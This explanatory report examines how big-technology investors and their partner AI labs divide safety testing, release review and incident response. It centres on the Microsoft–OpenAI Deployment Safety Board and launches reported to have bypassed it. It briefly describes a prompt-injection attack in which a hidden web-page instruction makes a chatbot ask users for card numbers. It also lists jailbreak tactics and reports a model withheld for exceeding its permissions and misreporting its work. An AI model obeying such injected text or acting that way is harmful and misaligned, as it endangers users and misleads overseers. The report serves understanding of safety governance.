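# How Big-Technology Investors and Their Partner AI Labs Divide Safety Work

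## The companies, their partnerships and the stages of safety work

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that develop large AI models, the software behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Much of their money and computing power comes from three far larger technology companies. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. All three run cloud businesses, which rent out computing power and software over the internet, and each sells its lab's models to its cloud customers. In this report, a "partner lab" is an AI developer whose models have been sold by a large technology company that also funded it. "Investor" refers to that larger company in all three of its roles, as shareholder, cloud supplier and reseller.

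These ties matter for safety because several companies may handle a model before anyone uses it. OpenAI may train a model, Microsoft may offer it on its cloud, Azure, and a bank may use it to build a customer-service assistant. Each company could test the model, filter its answers or watch for misuse, but each could also assume that another already has. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review advanced models before release. Anthropic's arrangements with Amazon and Google are looser.

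### Money and shares

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered all five companies to answer questions about their partnerships. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), lists publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. The two Anthropic figures are long out of date.

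Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, from the Argentine newspaper Ámbito, reports that in return Microsoft became the only company that could supply OpenAI's technology to businesses, and Azure became the only cloud on which OpenAI could run. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board after the failed attempt to oust OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Verge's *FTC investigating Microsoft Amazon Google investments OpenAI Anthropic* described that role as recent in January 2024.

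Microsoft's share of OpenAI fell from about 27% after OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's account of a Microsoft filing. Microsoft did not explain the latest drop. At the valuation reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), a 24% share would be worth about $300 billion before any dilution from the new shares, up from about $135 billion for Microsoft's larger share in October 2025.

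Google invested $300 million in Anthropic in February 2023 for about 10% of the company, and Amazon followed with $4 billion that September, according to The Verge. By the time Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, including $10 billion that Google spent on shares at the offering price. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Anthropic's final prospectus for the resulting stakes, which are 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google. Amazon also holds loan notes, and exchanging them all for shares would raise its stake to 23.6%.

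These Anthropic shares carry no votes. Amazon's convert to ordinary voting stock only when Amazon sells them, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the company is controlled by its seven founders, who have 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and by a trust that elects most of the board.

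| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First investment | $1 billion, 2019 | $4 billion, September 2023 | $300 million, February 2023 |
| Latest known stake | About 24%, September 2026 | 14.6%, November 2026 | 13.4%, November 2026 |
| Place on the lab's board | Non-voting observer as of January 2024 | Shares carry no vote for directors | Shares carry no vote for directors |
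| Resells the lab's models | Yes, but no longer exclusively | Yes | Yes |
| Builds competing models | Yes | Yes, the Nova models | Yes, the Gemini models |
| Figures from | Ars Technica, Infobae, The Verge | The Verge, Lichtenberg | The Verge, Lichtenberg |

Investors' influence comes from more than their votes. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Cloud marketplaces, including Microsoft's, accounted for only 11% of Anthropic's sales in 2023, but between January and September 2026 their share was about 44%. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the contracts it filed. Suppliers and sales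 channels of this size have many ways to push for what they want, but non-voting shares do not give an investor the right to stop a model's release.

### How the pairs became a web

Until 2025, each backer generally supported only one lab. The Microsoft–OpenAI agreement of October 28, 2025 loosened that pattern. Under the terms described by OpenAI (2025), OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, but Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Microsoft became free to pursue, alone or with other companies, artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people across most kinds of work. It kept long-term rights to OpenAI's technology. It also kept exclusivity over OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to OpenAI's models, so customers could reach the API only through Azure's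 servers.

OpenAI then announced a partnership with Amazon, and the same day OpenAI and Microsoft published a joint statement on what it did not change. Microsoft said that any "stateless" API call to an OpenAI model, meaning a request answered without memory of earlier ones, would still run on Azure, even if it came out of OpenAI's work with Amazon.

That ended on April 27, 2026. Under the amended agreement (Microsoft, 2026), OpenAI may serve all its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs to 2032, is no longer exclusive. New OpenAI products still go to Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling the models, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue until 2030, up to a cap. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk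 trial begins* gives OpenAI's rate as 20%, though Infobae reports that neither company has publicly confirmed it. Axios also reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had signalled an imminent expansion of Amazon's work with OpenAI, and that a similar deal with Google had become possible.

Microsoft made a multi-billion-dollar investment in Anthropic in late 2025, alongside the chip designer Nvidia, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic prepares for 2026 IPO as AI rivalry intensifies* (2025). Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a cloud computing deal with Microsoft that November and sells Claude through Microsoft's cloud as well as Amazon's and Google's. Microsoft bought more shares in the private sale that accompanied Anthropic's stock market listing. It now owns shares in both labs, supplies them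 with computing and resells their models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

Customers can now get the same model by more routes, which affects how far each safety measure reaches. Claude is available from Anthropic directly or from any of three clouds, and OpenAI is free to offer its models as widely. The results of a lab's pre-release checks apply on every route, provided that nobody changes the model or its settings along the way, but a safeguard added by one cloud protects only that cloud's customers.

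### One model, three stages

The FTC staff describe the AI industry as a stack of layers: chips, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. Take away the chips, and the other layers match the three points at which a company can add safeguards. At the model stage the safeguard is in the trained model itself, at the platform stage in the cloud service that offers it, and at the application stage in the product that somebody builds on it. (In the FTC's stack the cloud lies underneath the model, because training runs on it. On the way to the customer the cloud comes after.)

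Suppose that OpenAI trains a new model and Microsoft wants it for a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. Further training on examples and ratings teaches it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Before sharing the model, OpenAI runs capability tests, which measure what it can do, including things OpenAI would prefer it couldn't do. Testers might ask it to find exploitable flaws in software or troubleshoot a dangerous laboratory procedure. They may test a version without the trained refusals, because refusals hide what the model can do and a determined user may later get around them.

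A lab responds to the scores according to its safety framework, the published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a threshold. If a model scores high, the lab might have to guard the weights more closely or withhold the model until it has stronger safeguards.

Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. People or other AI models try to get past the model's refusals by inventing stories, using rare languages or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. Unlike a capability test, which produces a measurement, red teaming produces a list of failures. A short list may mean either that the model is robust or that the team had too little time. The lab then decides whether to release the model. If it does, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card is the main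 evidence most outsiders will see, and the lab writes it about its own product.

Microsoft then copies the model onto Azure's servers. At this platform stage, the cloud company can add safeguards around the model without changing its weights. These are usually filters, often small AI models that read each request and answer and block those they classify as harmful. The cloud company has to decide how strict the filters should be by default, which customers may loosen them, and who may buy access. It also makes its own release decision, since it doesn't have to list a model the day the lab launches it. Once customers start using the model, abuse monitoring begins, with automated or human checks of how they use it. Four hundred variations of a question about a poison from one account are easier to interpret than a single question, but only a company that can see the account's traffic can notice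 them.

At the application stage, Microsoft connects the model to Bing. A program runs a search based on the user's question, places the results in the model's input alongside Microsoft's standing instructions for the chatbot, and displays the reply. The model now reads web pages written by strangers, which exposes it to an attack called prompt injection. Someone can hide an instruction on a page for the chatbot to ask the user for a card number, and models do not reliably distinguish such text from the instructions of the company that runs them. OpenAI's testers can test for the general weakness, but they cannot test the finished search product unless Microsoft gives them access. The whole product therefore needs another round of red teaming, along with tests of its own filters, and Microsoft has to make a further decision about whether to launch and to how many users at first.

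Incident response, the last of the tasks, involves all three stages. A failure usually shows up first in the application, where a user complains or a journalist posts a screenshot. The team behind the search engine can switch off the feature within hours, and the cloud provider can tighten a filter or suspend a customer. If the fault is in the model's weights, a lasting fix requires more training, which is OpenAI's job in this example. The company that first learns of a problem may therefore have to rely on another company to fix it, and that company needs the records of what happened.

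Which company handles each stage depends on the product. In the Bing example, Microsoft runs both the platform and the application. When a bank builds an assistant on Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic, Amazon and the bank each handle one stage, and the bank probably has the fewest people who know how to red-team a model. For ChatGPT, OpenAI supplies both the model and the application, and a cloud company may do little more than provide the machines.

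### Four questions for each task

The question of who is responsible for a model's safety is therefore too broad to answer usefully. It has to be asked separately for each safety task, and for each task it divides into four questions.

The red teaming of the Bing chatbot could be done by OpenAI, Microsoft, both or neither. If Microsoft accepts OpenAI's results instead of producing its own, it is relying on OpenAI. This reliance can be sensible for the model by itself, but it is much less so for a product that OpenAI never tested.

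A published system card summarizes the evidence from safety tests. The transcripts of failed attacks, the test settings and the exact version of the model tested are far more informative, but a partner may or may not have a contractual right to see them.

Outsiders can easily confuse advising on a release with being able to stop it. A reviewer who finds a serious fault has little power if the launch goes ahead anyway, and a cloud provider that declines to list a model stops only its own sales of it.

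Answering for a failure can mean having to repair the damage, report it to a regulator, or pay the injured user. These duties may fall to three different companies, and a contract between two of them does not necessarily settle what either owes the user.

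## How the joint Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board worked

Microsoft (2023) spends two paragraphs on how the joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) worked. The paper, dated 26 October 2023, responded to the UK government's request for information on nine areas of practice ahead of an international AI safety summit it was hosting. Microsoft traces the board's processes back to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and presents them as something the companies did well before any law required it. This is Microsoft's own account, written two years later.

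### From threshold to product

Microsoft and OpenAI first worked together to define capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needed closer examination. Models that reached a threshold went to review "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". For example, putting a new model into ChatGPT would be a first release by OpenAI, and building the same model into Bing afterward would be a downstream deployment by Microsoft.

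Microsoft does not explain whether one review covered both the model and the search engine. A review of the model alone would reveal little about the finished search engine. If the search engine needed a second review, the board also had a say over Microsoft's products. Otherwise, Microsoft could build whatever it liked on a model that had passed review, subject only to its own checks.

Someone also had to decide whether a model had reached a threshold. Microsoft says the review included "model capability discovery", or finding out what a model can do, but the companies had to know something about a model's abilities before they could tell that it needed a review. They may have relied on a rough early measure, such as the amount of computing used in training, and left detailed tests for later. That would work well enough for a new generation of models. It would be harder to apply to a faster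 or cheaper version of an existing model, because the developer could argue that the old review still applied, and whoever settled that argument would decide whether the board saw the new version.

Once a model qualified, teams from both companies wrote documents about it for the board, which Microsoft calls "artefacts". The teams drew on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (its internal rules for building AI products) and on OpenAI's experience of training and releasing models. The documents recorded how the companies had mapped, measured and managed the model's risks, terms Microsoft takes from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Mapping means finding out what could go wrong, measuring means estimating how often those problems happen and how much the safeguards help, and managing means adding safeguards and controlling the release.

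The documents covered adversarial testing and third-party evaluations "as appropriate", so the companies could apparently leave out either. The board also depended on the teams whose work it was judging to write these documents. This is common in corporate review, and the documents may have been excellent. But Microsoft does not say whether the board could order more tests, and if it could not, it was in a weaker position to judge the work.

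After the joint review, Microsoft independently reviewed the finished product. The joint board therefore dealt mainly with the model stage, and Microsoft kept the final check on its own applications.

### What happened with GPT-4

Microsoft says the board reviewed several models but names only GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The joint testing for that review is easier to reconstruct than the review itself.

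Microsoft and OpenAI began red-teaming GPT-4 together in the late summer of 2022, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a paper on the safety of its new search chatbot. They tested the model without any additional safeguards. The testers looked for ways people might misuse it and noted its abilities and limits, work that the board's documents call mapping. Both companies used the results to improve the model, and Microsoft also used them to plan its first safeguards for Bing.

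Microsoft's paper describes measuring risks in Bing rather than in the bare model. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful, and a program used them to play the user. GPT-4 then labelled the conversations, following guidelines that Microsoft had adjusted until the model's labels largely agreed with those of human reviewers. To manage the risks, Microsoft added filters and standing instructions, admitted users from a waiting list and later capped the length of conversations, because very long ones had drifted into repetitive or oddly toned replies. It is unclear how much of this work reached the joint board and how much belonged only to Microsoft's own review.

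The threshold rule had to mention downstream deployment because the public could use GPT-4 in a Microsoft product before OpenAI released the model itself. Microsoft opened the new Bing, which ran on GPT-4 among other technologies, in February 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name a month later. A rule that covered only OpenAI's launches would have missed Bing.

Microsoft and OpenAI may not have released the same version of GPT-4. The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* argues that by the time Bing's chatbot appeared, OpenAI had already trained a version of GPT-4 on human ratings of its answers, and that Microsoft's chatbot did not use that version. The post is an outsider's reconstruction and calls it "very unclear" what access Microsoft had to OpenAI's models. If it is right, the two versions may have refused different requests, and a review of one would not automatically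 have covered the other.

Microsoft's account of the board gives neither the date nor the result of the GPT-4 review. The review could have come before or after Bing's February launch, and before or after the test that Microsoft reportedly ran in India. The two companies clearly tested GPT-4 together for months, but the papers on Bing and the board do not establish whether the board ever told them to wait, fix something or restrict the release.

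### What the board could make anyone do

Microsoft always describes the board's work as a review. It does not say that the board approved models, could reject them, or had to answer before a launch, so it is unclear whether the board could stop a launch or only comment on it.

Microsoft does not name the joint board's members in the paper, or say how many seats each company had or whether the members came from safety teams or from the teams that wanted to launch. In the same part of the paper, it names the chairs of its own Responsible AI Council as Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer.

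The voting rule matters just as much. If each company had three seats and its members voted together, a majority rule would give both companies a veto, because three votes out of six are not a majority. If the chair had a tie-breaking vote, the company that supplied the chair would have control. If the board only gave advice, the count would hardly matter. Microsoft does not describe any voting rule or say that either company had a veto.

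Microsoft's account of the joint board also doesn't give the thresholds for review, so an outsider cannot check whether a given model should have gone to the board. The companies' own safety frameworks are more detailed. An appendix to Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists capability thresholds for five areas: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyberoperations, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and requires safeguards even during development for a model that reaches "Critical". Microsoft's account of the joint board includes no such rules and no penalty for skipping a review.

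Court testimony in May 2026 gave some evidence that people inside OpenAI saw the review as an obligation. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, had sued the company over its conversion into a for-profit business. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video under oath that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4, to bypass a safety board. She said she did not believe this was true. An optional review would not need legal clearance to skip, so the exchange suggests that the review was at least expected. It doesn't show whether the board could have blocked the launch.

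### Joint board or OpenAI's own board

Harrison Dupré calls the body in Murati's testimony "an internal safety board", which suggests it belonged to OpenAI. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, a summary of the same trial, refers to "deployment-safety-board review" without saying whose board it was. In October 2023, weeks before GPT-4 Turbo came out, Microsoft had described a board of that name as joint. OpenAI did not announce its own advisory group until that December. All three accounts most likely concern the same board, and "internal" is probably a reporter's shorthand. OpenAI could have had a separate committee with a nearly identical name, but nothing in these accounts suggests it did.

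If the board belonged to OpenAI alone, OpenAI's executives could presumably change its rules or make exceptions to them, and skipping it would be an internal failure for OpenAI's directors to deal with. If the board was joint, Microsoft had a stake in every review. OpenAI's lawyers could advise on what the arrangement required, but they could not release OpenAI from a promise to Microsoft unless the arrangement let them. OpenAI would also have had grounds to complain if Microsoft launched something without going through the board.

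The joint review also gave Microsoft a regular opportunity to see OpenAI's safety evidence before a launch, in more detail than a system card contains. If OpenAI skipped the review, Microsoft might have had to rely on whatever OpenAI chose to send, or begin its own product review with less information. But a company that has sat on the reviewing board will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know about a risk.

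Having two companies on the board did not make its review independent, because both stood to gain from a prompt launch, Microsoft as an investor and reseller. But they had different reputations to protect and different customers who might complain, so one might notice a problem that the other had played down. A regulator or outside auditor with no financial interest in the launch would be a stronger check.

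### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its board committee

While Microsoft was describing the joint board to the UK government, OpenAI was building its own review system. It announced the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in December 2023, with the first version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said the group would bring together expertise from across the company, oversee risk assessment, and keep a fast-track process ready for emergencies.

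Under that first version, OpenAI's preparedness team tested models and wrote reports, and the advisory group reviewed them. Executives made the decision, but the board of directors could reverse it, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). The group had to send its reports to the executives and the directors at the same time, so executives couldn't keep a report they disliked from the directors. The commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed the directors' power to overrule because it gave them an alternative to firing the chief executive, which they had tried without success a month earlier.

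OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two documents that the advisory group now reviews for each model. A Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and a Safeguards Report explains how OpenAI designed its protections and checked that they work. The group uses both reports to judge how much risk remains and recommend whether to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, so the group cannot stop a deployment by itself.

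That power sits higher up, with the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's board of directors. When OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. At the end of the review OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named the members:

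- Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony

The same announcement gave the committee, "along with the full board", authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. It was unclear whether the committee could do this without the other directors. The following February, in an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that the committee itself "has the authority to delay a release". A delay is weaker than a ban on paper, but it can last a long time if the concerns are slow to resolve.

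By then the committee had already reviewed the launch of one model, o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It examined the criteria for judging whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of the safety tests. OpenAI has said more about who reviewed o1 than Microsoft said about who reviewed GPT-4. The committee's weakness is that company leadership briefs it on the tests, and a briefing can leave things out. OpenAI also promised the committee regular contact with safety staff and reports on monitoring after release, which give it some way to notice omissions.

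OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 moved the committee's chair, Kolter, further from the business. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation now formally controls the company that sells the models. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter would sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, where he would have "full observation rights" instead. He can observe the company's directors but cannot vote with them. As part of the arrangement, OpenAI formally committed, in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, to put safety and security before financial considerations in its decisions.

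| | Joint board | Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose body | Microsoft's and OpenAI's | OpenAI's | OpenAI's board of directors |
| Members | Microsoft does not name them | OpenAI leaders from across the company | Kolter and three others in September 2024 |
| What it sees | Documents by teams from both companies | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Briefings by leadership, contact with safety staff |
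| Stated power | Reviews models | Makes recommendations, which leadership can reject | Can delay a release |
| Described by | Microsoft | OpenAI | OpenAI |

The joint board was the only one of the three bodies that gave Microsoft a formal role in reviewing a model before OpenAI released it. None of the four committee members OpenAI named in 2024 came from Microsoft, and the advisory group consists of OpenAI's own leaders.

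OpenAI showed that it can hold a model back when it decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its assigned tasks and permissions, or for how it reported its work to users. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to the company as a whole. The advisory group may have recommended it and the committee may have insisted on it, or executives may have made it without prompting from either body.

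### Whether the joint board still meets

In October 2023 Microsoft wrote about the joint board in the present tense and said it expected the process "to evolve over time". OpenAI described its release process again in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff, and another before it goes to outside users. OpenAI says its decisions "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, but it does not list the joint board alongside them. The word "may" leaves open whether every decision goes to the two bodies.

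That omission is a reason to doubt that the joint board is still central to OpenAI's releases, but it doesn't prove that the companies abolished it. OpenAI was describing its own process, and could have left out a board that still meets under its partnership agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft could also contribute less formally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, includes consultation with "internal and external experts" among the sources for its risk assessments, and Microsoft's staff would fit that description.

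Evidence from Microsoft's side is just as indirect. *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says that Microsoft's own oversight covered every flagship model it added to the Azure OpenAI Service, the part of its cloud that sells OpenAI's models. Microsoft also uses "deployment safety" to describe its own release decisions, as in a chapter title of the *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), so its use of the term is not evidence that the joint board still operates.

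A joint board is harder to justify now that OpenAI can sell through Microsoft's rivals. When Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud partner, a review by the two companies covered nearly every way a customer could get an OpenAI model. Now Amazon would have little reason to accept a release decision in which Microsoft had a vote, and OpenAI would have little reason to offer Microsoft one. Azure still gets most new OpenAI products before rival clouds do, so the two companies have a practical reason to exchange safety evidence before a launch, with or without a board.

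Neither company's account makes clear whether the board still meets. If it doesn't, Microsoft can still refuse to offer a model on Azure or use it in its own products, but it no longer has a known formal role in deciding whether OpenAI releases that model elsewhere.

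## Launches reported to have gone ahead without the board's review

Four episodes from 2022 and 2023 raise doubts about how closely Microsoft and OpenAI followed the joint board's review process. Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had evaluated it. A few months later, it launched the new Bing, although OpenAI had reportedly advised it to wait. Sam Altman reportedly told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4 when it had approved only one. According to Mira Murati, Altman also wrongly told her in 2023 that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for a review of GPT-4 Turbo.

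Microsoft was behind two of these four cases and Altman behind the other two, though press accounts sometimes present them as one long evasion of the board. There is good evidence that a model reached the public without a review only for the India test. Some of the claims come from people who spoke under oath, and others from one journalist's summary of another's work.

Most of the sworn evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, tried in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* explains that Musk argued OpenAI had abandoned its charitable goals. His claim did not depend on whether any particular model had skipped a review, but his side used the reviews to argue that OpenAI had stopped taking its mission seriously. Musk also stood to gain from damaging OpenAI, because his company xAI competes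 with it. The jury watched video depositions, which are sworn interviews recorded before a trial, from Murati and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director.

### GPT-4 in India, late 2022

Late in 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft tested an early version of it on Bing users in India. In May 2026, Elon Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, as a witness in his lawsuit against the company. She told the jury that Microsoft had deployed the model before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that a director who had voted to fire Altman and an expert on nonprofit governance also testified that day. All three witnesses suggested that OpenAI was neglecting its mission.

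A month earlier the New Yorker had published a 16,000-word article on Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. In an interview about the article, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss three parts of it, including safety at OpenAI. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarizes the part on India. Farrow and Marantz too reported that Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. Microsoft made the decision, but it is unclear who at the company approved it.

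A review was almost certainly due, because by Microsoft's own account the review process already existed, covered downstream deployments and applied to GPT-4. Microsoft could argue that a small test is neither a release nor a deployment. Search companies constantly test changes on a fraction of their users, and such tests can produce evidence that a safety review needs. But these were ordinary users, not hired testers, and according to Madhyamam they did not know they were using GPT-4. If a live test doesn't count as deployment, a company can give an unreviewed model to any number of people by calling it a test.

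The two companies had already begun red-teaming the model together, but Microsoft skipped the step where people from both companies would have reviewed the results and judged whether the model was ready for the public.

OpenAI's part in the episode is less clear. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised Microsoft against the test, but also that OpenAI's leadership did not know about it at the time. Both can be true if the advice came from staff who didn't tell their superiors, or if "leadership" means the board of directors. The warning may instead have been about Bing's public launch, since the Wall Street Journal had reported a very similar one about that. This matters for judging Altman, who either knew about the test and kept it from the directors, or didn't know because the people who did had failed to tell him.

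Microsoft's account changed. In February 2023, as reports of the Indian tests spread, the company said it had been testing a chat feature built on earlier models in India since 2020. In June 2024 a Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the New York Times that GPT-4 had not been part of the tests, but Microsoft later confirmed that it had. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the New Yorker's article of April 2026, but Microsoft may well have corrected itself much sooner. Madhyamam was summarising the magazine's account of an exchange between Microsoft and a newspaper nearly two years earlier, so its order of events is doubtful.

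The 2023 statement could have been accurate and still misleading. Microsoft may have tested older models from 2020 and added GPT-4 in late 2022, but readers would have concluded that Indian users had seen only old technology. The denial to the New York Times was wrong. It may have been an honest mistake by a press office that didn't know which model had been running, but that would also be worrying, because a company that deploys its partner's unreleased model ought to be able to find out quickly where it did so.

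Madhyamam reports that Microsoft confirmed the use of GPT-4. The evidence that the board's review was missing comes instead from Campbell's testimony, the New Yorker's investigation and a book about OpenAI by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. These accounts may share some sources, but together they make a solid case.

By late November 2022, according to Futurism, Indian users testing the chatbot were complaining on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum about the kind of behaviour that later made the new Bing notorious. Microsoft therefore had more than two months' warning from users before it launched the chatbot in the West. GPT-4 may not have been at fault, because Microsoft had also been testing older models in India. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not revealing at first that it had tested the chatbot in India or what it had learned there, and pointed out that transparency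 was one of Microsoft's principles for responsible AI.

Nobody seems to have faced consequences for the missed review. Jacob Hilton, a researcher quoted in the New Yorker's investigation, said it was "kind of completely ignored".

### Bing's public launch, February 2023

Microsoft waited until mid-March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, to confirm that the Bing preview had been running on an early version of the model for five weeks (Fortune, 2023).

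By then the preview had drawn widespread bad publicity. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and told him that he was not happily married. The newspaper ran the story on its front page. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI hurried to reassure the public, and that users in India appeared to have encountered the same personality months earlier.

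According to a Wall Street Journal report of June 2023, OpenAI's team warned Microsoft about the possible consequences of too early a deployment of a chatbot built on an unreleased version of GPT-4, but Microsoft launched it anyway. *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (Dixit, 2023) summarises the report.

The launch is easy to confuse with the India test because both involved Bing, an early version of GPT-4 and an impatient Microsoft, and both reportedly went against OpenAI's advice. But Microsoft could have ignored that advice without skipping a review. OpenAI could have asked for more time and been refused, and the launch could still have passed every check the two companies had agreed on.

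Microsoft has not said when the joint board reviewed GPT-4, so it is unclear whether the board approved the Bing launch. If the review came before February, the board had perhaps two or three months after the India test to do it, and could have used the complaints from India as evidence if Microsoft passed them on. If the review came between the Bing launch and OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March, Microsoft had twice given users access to the model before the board reviewed it.

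An earlier body may also have approved the launch before the joint board took its later form. This would fit Microsoft's account only if the 2021 review process came before the formal board. If so, the India test would also have fallen under the earlier body, and later descriptions of a test that bypassed the "Deployment Safety Board" would be using that body's newer name. Microsoft would still have had a review to go through in both cases, since it says the process already existed.

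The reported warning suggests that OpenAI either could not or would not use the joint board to block the launch, since its staff would otherwise hardly have needed to plead with Microsoft for more time. The board may have been able only to advise, or OpenAI may have chosen not to object formally because Microsoft was paying for its computing and had just agreed to invest billions more. The argument over Bing's launch is known only from press reports, while sworn testimony covers the India test and GPT-4 Turbo.

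### The features that Altman said were approved

Probably in December 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had cleared three enhancements to GPT-4, all of them "somewhat controversial". Toner asked for the documents and found that the committee had approved only one. The story comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes a published excerpt from Hagey's book. The excerpt drew on insiders' accounts.

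Toner found that the directors had received a false report about the state of the reviews. Her account does not include a launch. The two unapproved enhancements may have reached users without a review, the committee may have approved them later, or OpenAI may have dropped them.

While preparing for the board meeting, Altman may have mistaken requests that the committee was still considering for ones it had approved, especially if nobody expected it to refuse. But he was wrong about two of the three enhancements, and he was speaking to the board that oversaw him. Its members would have kept believing him if Toner had not asked for the paperwork.

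Microsoft's account does not make clear whether the joint board approved models or only commented on them. Hagey's sources say the board approved some proposals and not others, and kept records that a director could inspect. They also say it considered additions to GPT-4 one at a time, rather than giving a single verdict on the whole model. If they are right, the board did more than offer general advice, although the companies may still have been free to launch something it had not approved.

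Altman did not tell the directors about the India test either. According to Madhyamam's summary, he did not mention it during a board meeting, and Tasha McCauley, another director, learned of it informally afterwards. This may have been the same meeting at which he described the three enhancements as approved. If so, the directors left believing that the joint board had approved features it had not, and unaware that Microsoft had bypassed that board.

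### GPT-4 Turbo, autumn 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. Threshold rules work poorly for this kind of update, and someone at OpenAI had to decide whether the joint board should review it.

Murati testified that Altman wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared the model to skip the board. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel. Harrison Dupré treats this as the most striking part of her testimony. Her wider complaint, as quoted by Khaleej Times, was that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" and was creating chaos. She described her criticism as entirely about management.

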